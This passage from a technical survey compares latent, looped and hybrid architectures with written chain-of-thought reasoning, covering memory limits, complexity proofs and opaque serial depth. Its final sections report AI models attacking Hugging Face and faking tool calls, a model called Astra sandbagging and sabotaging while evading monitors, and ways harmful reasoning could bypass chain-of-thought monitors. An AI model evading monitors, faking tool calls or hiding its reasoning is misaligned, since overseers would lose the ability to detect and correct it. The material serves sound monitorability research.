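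The ProsQA result is weaker evidence of what continuous thoughts contribute, although it looks more impressive at first. Training in stages raised accuracy to 95.5% without any continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues suggest that the other models weren't limited by a lack of computing capacity on this task.

They also looked at what the thoughts contained by making the model switch back to text early. In one puzzle, the most likely next step after one thought had a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a step on a different branch. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several paths open and drops the bad ones later, whereas writing out a chain commits it to one path at each step.

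### Does more looping help Huginn?

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens of text and code. The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging 32. More loops improved most scores. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 23.0% with 4 loops to 38.2% with 32. On GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt, it rose from zero with one loop to 34.8% with 32.

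Huginn is harder to compare with an ordinary model. After 180 billion training tokens, it scored 9.0% on GSM8K, while a version that ran the middle block only once scored 1.8%. Both had the same number of trainable weights, but Huginn used far more compute, which makes the scores hard to compare directly.

Huginn also wrote out its reasoning in these GSM8K tests, so they don't show whether loops can replace written steps. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, made it answer immediately:

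| Loops | GSM8K, answer only |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% |
| 32 | 4.9% |
| 256 | 4.6% |

With written steps, the corresponding score was 24.9%, or 38.1% with more lenient marking. Running 64 times as many loops added only one and a half percentage points.

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in the hidden states. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should reach 6 before 7. For 67 problems that Huginn got right, they converted the hidden states after each loop into predicted tokens. The intermediate result and the final answer both became likely within the first few loops, with no sign that the intermediate result came first. Their methods could have missed a subtler process. Huginn was also weak at this task, solving only 19% of such problems.

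Later tests of Huginn found little benefit from deep looping either. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Huginn's GSM8K accuracy rose from 26.7% to 38.2% as the loops increased from 8 to 16, but reached only 39.7% with 64 loops. Scores this high suggest that the model was writing out its reasoning. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) tracked the hidden states for 2,585 tokens and found none that settled on a stable value. To fix this, it trained a small add-on that keeps the states after 16 to 128 loops close to the state after 8. The add-on makes extra loops safer but doesn't make them compute anything new.

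*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines eight looped models and separates those that carry their state forward, such as Ouro, from those that read the input again on every loop, such as Huginn. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Huginn and Ouro often beat larger ordinary models on popular benchmarks. Looping therefore makes good use of a limited number of weights, but that is a smaller achievement than replacing a long chain of thought.

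### Two models that match written reasoning

Two looped models from 2026 did about as well as versions of the same base model that reason in writing.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes LOTUS, a method applied to a Llama model with three billion parameters. LOTUS places a fixed number of blank positions between the question and the answer, in blocks that each stand for one reasoning step. The model processes all these positions together several times, then writes the answer. It scored within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K and higher on average on other sets of mathematics problems. The reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast as writing short equations and 6.9 times as fast as writing full sentences.

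Earlier latent methods matched written reasoning on small models such as GPT-2 but fell behind on models with more than a billion parameters. Fan and colleagues say this is because methods like Coconut still produce their thoughts one at a time and have no clear training target for them.

LLoCoT, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, refines 64 hidden vectors together in two loops, samples their final values from a distribution it predicts, and then writes a program. It averaged 63.6% across four versions of the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, compared with 63.2% for the same base model trained to reason in writing.

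However, a version trained only on answers scored 62.7%. Written reasoning barely helped on these tasks, so matching its score doesn't prove much. More loops didn't help either. In a simpler variant of LLoCoT, the average was 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight.

Neither result shows that loops can replace a written trace of thousands of steps. GSM8K problems take only a few calculations, and the written reasoning in the LLoCoT comparison averaged about 80 tokens. Both models also use a fixed number of hidden positions and loops, so they can't do more computation on a harder problem, as a model writing a chain of thought can.

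### Why hidden steps are hard to supervise

During training, a written solution provides the correct token at every step. The model can train on all the tokens at once, because the correct earlier ones are already available. A hidden step has no correct answer, because many different vectors could represent the same running total and nobody knows in advance which would be most useful. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls direct supervision of these states infeasible, and gives that as the reason for Coconut's staged training.

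A model can in principle be trained on the final answer alone, but the training signal then has to travel back through every hidden step. Coconut did slightly worse when trained this way than a model with no thoughts (14.4% against 16.5%). The same problem came up with multiplication, where a model large enough for the task didn't learn the intermediate values it needed through ordinary training. Some looped designs are trained only on the final output, including the one in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which adds special components to keep the repeated updates stable.

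Sequential steps also make training slow. With n continuous thoughts, Coconut needs n + 1 sequential forward passes for every training example. Geiping and colleagues limited the computation needed to train their looped model by backpropagating through only the last eight loops.

Huginn was trained on ordinary text, so its training required no worked solutions. But training a model to predict the next token doesn't force it to use its loops. Two training runs failed before one succeeded. In the first, the hidden states became almost identical at every position. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Changes to the scaling of the hidden states and a lower learning rate solved the problem.

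The most successful methods get their training targets from written reasoning. LOTUS trains each blank position to predict the matching token of a written solution, all in parallel, so its hidden steps can be decoded into something close to the original text. LLoCoT uses another network to compress a complete written solution into 64 vectors, which serve as the targets. Both methods avoid writing the steps when they answer a question, but a person or a model had to write them for the training data.

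A model that computes L steps per token would have training targets for only some of those steps. At L = 50, the trace would include the correct state after every fiftieth step but not the 49 states in between. Zhou and Lu suspect that this computation would be hard to learn from text alone. Training on the missing states would require recording the full trace, even if the finished model never writes it out.

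## How much a hidden state can remember

Repeating a model's layers gives it more steps, but not necessarily more room to store results. For example, a loop that overwrites the same few vectors a million times can still store only what fits in those vectors. Writing out the computation adds both steps and storage, because each token is another step and stays in the text for later steps to read.

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) defines persistent memory as the information that a model can change and carry from one reasoning step to the next. This excludes the weights and the input, which the model can read but not change, and the KV cache of written tokens, which software can recompute from the text.

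### Counting the bits

A compressed loop carries over a fixed number of vectors, called slots. With vectors of d numbers, p bits per number and a vocabulary of V tokens, Zhang's count is:

| Design | What carries over | Persistent memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed loop | s slots | s × d × p |
| Loop over the full sequence | a vector at each of n positions | n × d × p |
| Scratchpad | the ℓ tokens written so far | ℓ × log₂ V |

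A hidden state with 8 slots of 512 numbers, at 16 bits per number, holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so about 3,855 tokens can hold as much. A longer scratchpad can hold more than a loop that updates this hidden state, however many times the loop runs. With the same width and precision, a loop over a full sequence of 1,000 positions holds 8.2 million bits, as much as about 482,000 tokens.

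These figures are upper limits. Ordinary English is predictable, so a token of written reasoning usually carries far less than 17 bits, and models can use only part of a vector's capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it with at least 99% accuracy. An input vector of Llama-3.2-1B contains 2,048 numbers, which have enough bits to encode about 1,931 tokens. The model reproduced up to 512 tokens of text from books, some of which it could have guessed, and 316 tokens of random words. Each text required a separate search for the best vector. When a model compresses text itself, it can store only about ten tokens per vector without losing any.

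### Running a long loop in little memory

Zhang proved that an ordinary computer with little memory can imitate a compressed loop, however long the loop runs. The computer can reread the input as often as necessary but can't write on it, and only its working memory counts. To update a slot, it goes through the input and the old slots three times:

1. It finds the highest match between the slot's query and any key.
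2. It adds up the exponentials of all the matches, measured relative to the highest one.
3. It uses that total to turn the matches into weights, and adds up the weighted values.

For each slot, the computer recomputes the keys and values one by one and keeps only the running result. It then applies the feed-forward network and stores the new slot beside the old ones. Once every slot has a new version, the computer discards the old ones and reuses the same memory for the next iteration.

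For T iterations, this takes on the order of s·d·p + log n + log T bits. In the example, the old and new slots take 131,072 bits together. Tracking the position in a million-token input takes another 20 bits, and counting the iterations takes 20 bits for a million or 30 for a billion.

This limits which problems such a loop can solve. A problem is P-complete if a computer can solve it in polynomial time and can translate every other polynomial-time problem into it using only logarithmic memory. Evaluating a Boolean circuit is an example. If a compressed loop could solve a P-complete problem with a state that grows only polylogarithmically with the input, a computer could solve every polynomial-time problem in polylogarithmic memory by translating it and simulating the loop. Complexity theorists generally assume this is impossible, though it hasn't been proved. If they are right, these loops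 can't solve any P-complete problem, even with polynomially many iterations. A chain of thought with polynomially many tokens can solve them, because it can simulate circuits and Turing machines.

The result doesn't apply to loops over the full sequence, such as Huginn or the looped transformers in Xu and Sato's comparison. Their state grows with the input, so simulating them in the same way needs memory proportional to n. With enough blank positions added to the text, they can also solve P-complete problems. Even when Huginn overwrites old cache entries, it stores something for every token. For a scratchpad that erases finished work, only the tokens still in the text count as memory.

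### Following several chains at once

Zhang tested the effect of the number of slots with pointer chasing. Each problem had 16 cells that pointed to one another and up to eight starting cells. The model had to follow all the chains for four hops and name every endpoint, and an answer counted only if all the endpoints were right. Zhang trained small compressed loops with 1 to 16 slots and, for comparison, a loop that updated a vector for each of the 16 cells. All of them ran for 16 iterations. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

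| Chains | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 93% | 94% | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| 2 | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 8 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 54% | 100% |

With fewer slots than chains, the models nearly always failed, which fits the idea that each slot tracks one chain. The slots can't have run out of bits. A position among 16 cells takes four bits, and each slot had 64 numbers, so one slot had ample room for all eight positions. Zhang therefore treats the slots as registers that hold one item each.

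Having enough slots didn't guarantee success. The model scored only 4% on eight chains with eight slots, and its ten runs with 16 slots ranged from 11% to 99%. The full-sequence loop also had 16 vectors of the same width, but it solved the task every time. Both designs had the same amount of memory, so the difference must come from how easily each one learns the task.

Zhang kept the number of iterations fixed, so the experiment doesn't test whether extra loops could make up for missing slots. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) found a partial trade-off between memory and loops on hard Sudoku puzzles. A looped model failed completely without additional memory tokens, and with more of them it could stop after fewer loops. But the model also kept a vector for each position in the puzzle, so it wasn't a compressed loop in Zhang's sense.

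### Layers with a fixed-size state

Some language models replace attention in many of their layers with a recurrent layer, which keeps a state of fixed size and updates it once for every token it reads. In linear attention, one of the simplest versions, the state S is a table of numbers. For each token, the layer adds the product of a value v and a key k, and it reads the table with a query q:

S ← S + v·kᵀ  output = S·q

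If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a query that equals one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. But keys of 64 numbers allow only 64 such directions, and beyond 64 pairs the stored values begin to interfere with each other.

A variant called DeltaNet reduces the interference by removing what the state holds under a key before writing the new value. Gated DeltaNet also lets older content fade:

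S ← α(S − β(S·k)kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ

The layer computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. Suppose the state holds 5 under some key and the new value is 8. If α and β are both 1, the 8 replaces the 5. If α is 1 and β is ½, the state holds 6.5 after the update.

The fixed size saves a great deal of memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer. The state of one Gated DeltaNet layer has about 550,000 numbers and takes 1.05 MiB at 16 bits per number. An ordinary attention layer of similar size needs 512 MiB to store the keys and values for about 32,000 tokens.

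But a fixed state can hold only so much. Zhang also trained small models with gated linear attention to read pairs of keys and values and then give the values for four of the keys. These are average accuracies over five runs, with a larger dimension meaning a larger state:

| State dimension | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 23% | 10% |
| 16 | 98% | 67% | 38% |
| 32 | 100% | 89% | 80% |
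| 64 | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| 128 | 100% | 99% | 96% |

Ordinary attention was almost perfect for every number of pairs. Plain linear attention, without the gates, got at most 11% right with 16 pairs, whatever its state size. This failure is probably due more to the training than to the state's capacity, because plain linear attention was among the best recurrent designs on a similar task when Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tried several learning rates in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*.

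Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the number of pairs a layer can recall is proportional to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the layer uses 512 bits of state to store a pair containing 24 bits of information. Still, a single DeltaNet layer with the state size they used in their language models recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens.

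Ordinary language-model training makes poor use of this capacity. In a sample of web text, only about 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text, so the models got little training in recall. In the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within texts and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. Recall improved without a larger state, although general language modelling got slightly worse.

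A model with only recurrent layers still has limited memory when it writes out its steps, because it reads its chain of thought through the same fixed-size state. A compressed loop, by contrast, can attend to the original input again on every iteration. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved that recurrent models whose memory grows more slowly than the input can't reliably look up an item in a long list, even with a chain of thought. Adding a single attention layer at the end lets these models solve any polynomial-time problem with a chain of thought.

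### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Hybrid models, which combine the two kinds of layer, can sometimes manage without a scratchpad where models with only one kind can't. Steifer proved this in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) for a task called parity-conditioned retrieval. The model reads n bits and then a position j. It must answer yes if the bit at position j differs from the parity of the whole list, and no if they match. The list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 has parity 1, so the answer is yes for position 2, which holds a 0, and no for position 3, which holds a 1.

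Steifer's hybrid has one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers. The recurrent layer tracks the parity as it reads, switching between two states at every 1. One attention layer then finds the requested position, and the other fetches the bit stored there. A feed-forward network combines that bit with the parity, so the model answers in one pass.

To compute parity, a model with only attention needs a scratchpad that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length. In Steifer's setting, every stored number has a fixed number of bits. After rounding, an attention head can give weight to only a limited number of positions, so a forward pass can compute only what AC0 circuits can. The proof then replaces the scratchpad with a circuit that tries every possible scratchpad at once, as in Li and colleagues' argument about short chains. Constant-depth circuits without threshold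 gates need exponentially many gates to compute parity, and the circuit for a short scratchpad has too few.

This bound is of little use at practical lengths because its exponent shrinks as the circuit gets deeper. For an 80-layer model, the exponent is below 1/80, and a million to the power of 1/80 is only about 1.2. Amiri and colleagues prove a much stronger, linear bound for parity, but it applies only to hard attention.

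A model with only recurrent layers fails for lack of memory. When it has read the list but not yet the position, its state must already determine the answer for every possible j. At least 2^(n−1) different sets of answers are possible, so the state needs at least n − 1 bits. As in the proof for majority, a scratchpad doesn't help, because two lists that lead to the same state also lead to the same written steps. But one recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid can hold about 8.8 million bits, so in practice a model would probably fail to store the bits correctly on lists much too short for this bound to apply.

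Steifer's construction for the hybrid is also delicate. Each bit of the list appears as two tokens, because the version of Gated DeltaNet in Qwen's models can't switch states in one update. The parity state persists only because of rounding. It consists of the smallest positive number the format allows, and three quarters of that number rounds back up to it. Steifer ran no experiments, so it isn't known whether training would produce this solution.

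### How the precision changes the result

Merrill and colleagues proved a similar advantage for hybrids on a task they call state-based recall. A program contains a list of bits and five variables that each point to a place in the list. The program swaps the variables many times, and the model must then output the bit that one of them points to. A hybrid can track the swaps in its recurrent layers and then fetch the bit with attention, or fetch all five bits first and then track the swaps.

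The two proofs make different assumptions:

| | Steifer | Merrill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per stored number | fixed | grow with log n |
| Attention | ordinary weights, rounded | equal weight on the best matches |
| Scratchpad | allowed | none |
| Limit on attention alone | proved outright | depends on an unproved assumption |

Steifer lets a layer use wider temporary registers for some sums, such as the total of the attention weights, as long as it rounds the result before passing it on. The length of the vectors can also grow with log n.

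With more precise numbers, attention alone can compute parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that does so and proves that one layer isn't enough. Steifer's task therefore separates hybrids from attention-only models only at low precision. Following the swaps of five variables is probably harder than parity. It is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can solve. A transformer that writes out no steps can solve only problems in TC0, so it can't follow the swaps for programs of every length unless TC0 and NC1 are the same, which most theorists doubt.

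Merrill and colleagues also trained small four-layer models on these tasks. The table shows their accuracy with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both:

| Task | Guessing | Attention only | Recurrent only | Hybrid | Hybrid without exact swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the variables | 20% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Looking up a bit | 50% | 96% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Both together | 50% | 54% | 64% | 100% | 57% |

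The last column shows the effect of a small change to the Gated DeltaNet update. With a suitable key, the standard update can turn the pair (3, 7) into (5, 5), which loses the order. Merrill and colleagues doubled the amount that the update subtracts, which turns (3, 7) into (7, 3). According to them, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear don't use this change, so not all theoretical results about hybrids apply to those models.

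The table shows only the best of several training runs for each model. The training programs for the tasks with swaps also included lines revealing variables' values partway through, so the models again learned hidden computation with the help of written intermediate results. The recurrent model's difficulty with looking up a bit in the list is probably a training problem, since its state has thousands of numbers per layer and the list has only 128 bits.

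At full size, Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That doesn't show that it needs fewer reasoning tokens. On coding benchmarks, it scored lower than Olmo 3 after the main stage of training (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly higher after the next (32.9 against 32.1).

Recurrent layers can't always replace attention. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model applies several functions in sequence, looking up each result in a table. In the smallest case, three attention layers are enough, but one attention layer followed by 4,096 linear-attention layers fails on long enough inputs. Those inputs are far longer than any real text, as they are in Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem, which this result extends.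 For a model with as many heads and as much precision as Qwen2.5-7B, the input length would be a number with more than 4,800 digits.

Trained hybrids also seem to rely on attention to look things up. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), researchers had hybrids read a text, then reset either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. They concluded that the recurrent state doesn't work as a memory for retrieving particular items.

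## What the comparison means for reading chains of thought

Written reasoning is useful to people as well as to the model. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A policy researcher quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. Developers also run automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that they can block or review the model's actions. These monitors would have less to read if the model did the same work in hidden states.

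### Why long reasoning has to pass through tokens

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explain why monitoring might work:

1. In a transformer, only written tokens carry information from later layers back to earlier ones, so a single pass can do only so many steps in sequence.
2. Some tasks need more steps in sequence than that.
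3. On those tasks, the model has to write some of its intermediate results as tokens.
4. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand those tokens.

Some researchers expect many of the most severe risks to involve tasks that models can't do without writing out their reasoning. For example, a model that tried to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed would need to plan ahead. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't have to. When they cheat on a task, their reasoning often contains phrases like "Let's hack", which a monitor can catch. But when a task doesn't require written reasoning, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

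The argument's best-supported claim is that a forward pass has a fixed depth, which follows from the design of ordinary transformers. The claim doesn't hold for models like Coconut, which feed hidden states back in as input without writing out tokens.

The need for serial work is less certain, because the theory depends partly on unproved assumptions and the tasks that require written steps keep changing. For example, short arithmetic expressions were hard for GPT-5.2 without written steps, but not for GPT-5.5. Korbak and colleagues expect the argument to cover fewer tasks as models can do more in their activations.

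A task can also be long while its harmful part is short. An agent may need thousands of tokens to write a program but very little reasoning to decide to hide a flaw in it. By this argument, some of the reasoning will appear in the text, but the incriminating part may not. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) applies this to the Hugging Face attack, in which the models faked tool calls. To escape oversight, a model only has to find a way to fake its tool calls, rather than plan the whole escape in one pass. Faking them may then give it time to think unmonitored.

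The architecture doesn't guarantee that people can understand the tokens. Korbak and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on final answers could make the text drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good or is short could make the text a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions.

Tests so far partly support the idea that necessary reasoning is hard to hide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models struggled to evade a monitor while solving tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. But a transformer can in theory hide a computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning would produce a model that evades monitors.

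More recent results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without getting caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as we would expect from the argument above. But in most of these tests, testers told Astra to evade the monitors, and in other tests it violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

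### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model could compute in sequence without producing anything readable. They break the computation down into a circuit of simple gates instead of counting layers, because a layer in one design can do much more than a layer in another. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number.

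Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a circuit that doesn't pass through any point people can interpret, such as a written token. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without a size limit, a huge table listing the output for every possible input could make a deep computation look shallow.

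Nobody can search through all possible circuits, but any one of them gives an upper bound. Take a small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, which gives a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies a function (1), which gives 4.
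- The output takes one round of multiplication and two of addition, which gives 3.

The total is 9. The same kind of count gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
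| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on depth, because attention can add up T numbers in log₂ T rounds. Doubling the text adds only 20 to the depth of the largest model.

Working out these bounds by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that derives them from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than those worked out by hand, because it follows the code as written and misses some ways to make the circuit shallower.

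They used the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Their example had 28 layers, each with 64 experts, and used eight per token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. They concluded that the design probably reduces depth.

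Later figures for Gemma 4 suggest the opposite. The program computes a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, but only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. These models differ in other ways too, and the bound depends on how programmers wrote the code, so the evidence doesn't settle whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower in general.

The differences between architectures are much larger. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, and K the number of hidden thoughts. The example uses 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers, a text of 131,072 tokens and 1,000 hidden thoughts, and ignores constant factors.

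| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L · (log T + log D) | 2,400 |
| Recurrent layers | (L + T) · log D | 1.7 million |
| Hidden thoughts, as in Coconut | L · K · (log T + log D) | 2.4 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | no limit in these terms | |

The figure for recurrent layers assumes that the model has to update its state one token at a time, but some recurrent layers don't need to. A Gated DeltaNet layer multiplies its old state by one matrix and adds another, and a circuit can merge two such updates into one of the same form. The circuit can then merge a long series of updates in pairs, just as it can add a long list of numbers in pairs, so its depth grows much more slowly than the length of the text.

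### What an upper bound leaves open

A high bound on depth shows that the architecture leaves room for long hidden reasoning, but only experiments can show whether a model uses it. Gemma 3 27B's depth of 11,662 is a count of gates, many of which only add up the products in a matrix multiplication, so the model can't necessarily carry out that many useful steps of reasoning before it writes a token. Trained models also use their depth poorly. Huginn, for example, gained very little from extra loops when it had to answer immediately.

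A low limit on depth rules out some hidden computations, but perhaps not enough. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes their view that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. Current models are thousands of gates deep, and nobody knows how much depth a model would need to plan something harmful.

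### DiffusionGemma

Opaque serial depth also depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines a model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes, rather than writing one token after another. After each pass, DiffusionGemma keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the others with random ones.

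The model also carries a vector for each position into the next pass. This vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model splits its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog", the vector lies about halfway between the two. The model can therefore keep several options open without showing this in its text.

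If people can't read these vectors, all 48 passes count as a single hidden computation:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The factor of 28.6 is the worst case. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

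To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the information about the few most probable tokens in each one. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, whether they kept the top eight tokens at each position or only those with a probability above 3%. The tokens they kept were mostly guesses at the final text, either at the same position or close by. So most of what passes between the steps seems to be readable, and the factor of 1.1 is probably closer to the truth.

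However, readable snapshots don't show how the model got from one to the next. Any token in the block can change at any pass, and later words can influence earlier ones, so the reasoning doesn't have to follow the order of the text. In tests of how much a monitor can learn from the output, DiffusionGemma still did about as well as Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues caution that this result depends on how developers built and trained this model. A large amount of reinforcement learning, for example, could make the vectors much harder to read.

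### Redwood Research's measure and proposal

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a stricter rule for what counts as readable. A point in the circuit qualifies only if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned from human-readable material, such as text or code, to produce tokens at that point.
- Developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as Coconut's hidden thoughts or invented tokens with no meaning in human language.
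- Developers haven't modified the model to treat its tokens as a code for something else.
- Training doesn't send gradients back through the tokens, because that could give them meanings unrelated to language.

By this rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth regardless of how much researchers can read in its vectors. Redwood Research considers work on reading these vectors useful, but doubts that it can replace readable text and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

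For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4 · log₂(vector length) + log₂(text length) + 17)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so its depth on a text of 8,192 tokens is 80 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 6,560. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Running all the layers k times before each token multiplies the depth by k, and a thousand Coconut-style thoughts multiply it by a thousand.

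The main advantage of this number is that anyone who knows a model's design and training plan can calculate it before training begins. But the depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish, or if developers train a model to do several written steps in a single pass without adding layers, which leaves less to read. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to track depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. It also acknowledges that the definition overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it counts operations that run in a long sequence but do very little computation.

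The measure is the basis for Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks AI companies to disclose the following:

- The depth of all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside party would verify the figures and could do so through interviews with employees, without seeing the design.
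- Evidence about how well people can monitor these models, for example from tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Outside experts would check the results and run experiments of their own.
- A policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, including how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

Companies currently disclose less than this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for four indicators it defined, covering the quality of the chain of thought and how well monitoring works. None of the companies published all four.

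In September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra repeats some of its layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is still far from the depth of a model that reasons entirely in hidden states. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that this depth could be an adjustable setting that is currently low. An ordinary model can't gain layers after training, but a model that repeats its layers might be able to repeat them more times with little or no retraining. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra with a much greater depth, and whether it would then perform better.

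Astra may be harder to monitor for reasons other than repeated layers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when they are better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

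### Tokens as state and tokens as explanation

Discussions of chain of thought often run together three different claims about the written tokens. Each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| The model needs written tokens for this task | Switch its reasoning off and see whether it fails |
| The tokens carry the computation | Change what they contain and see whether the answer changes |
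| Their plain meaning explains the computation | Reword them without changing the meaning and see whether the model does as well |

A model can benefit from tokens that carry nothing, such as filler.

Tokens can also carry a computation without explaining it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who forgets everything every ten seconds and can add only one word to the board in each interval. The board has to contain whatever the person needs in order to continue, but it can leave out the mental arithmetic done between words and use private abbreviations that would mislead anyone else.

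They also use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, multiply the first by the last, the second by the second-to-last and so on, then add the products:

42 = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1

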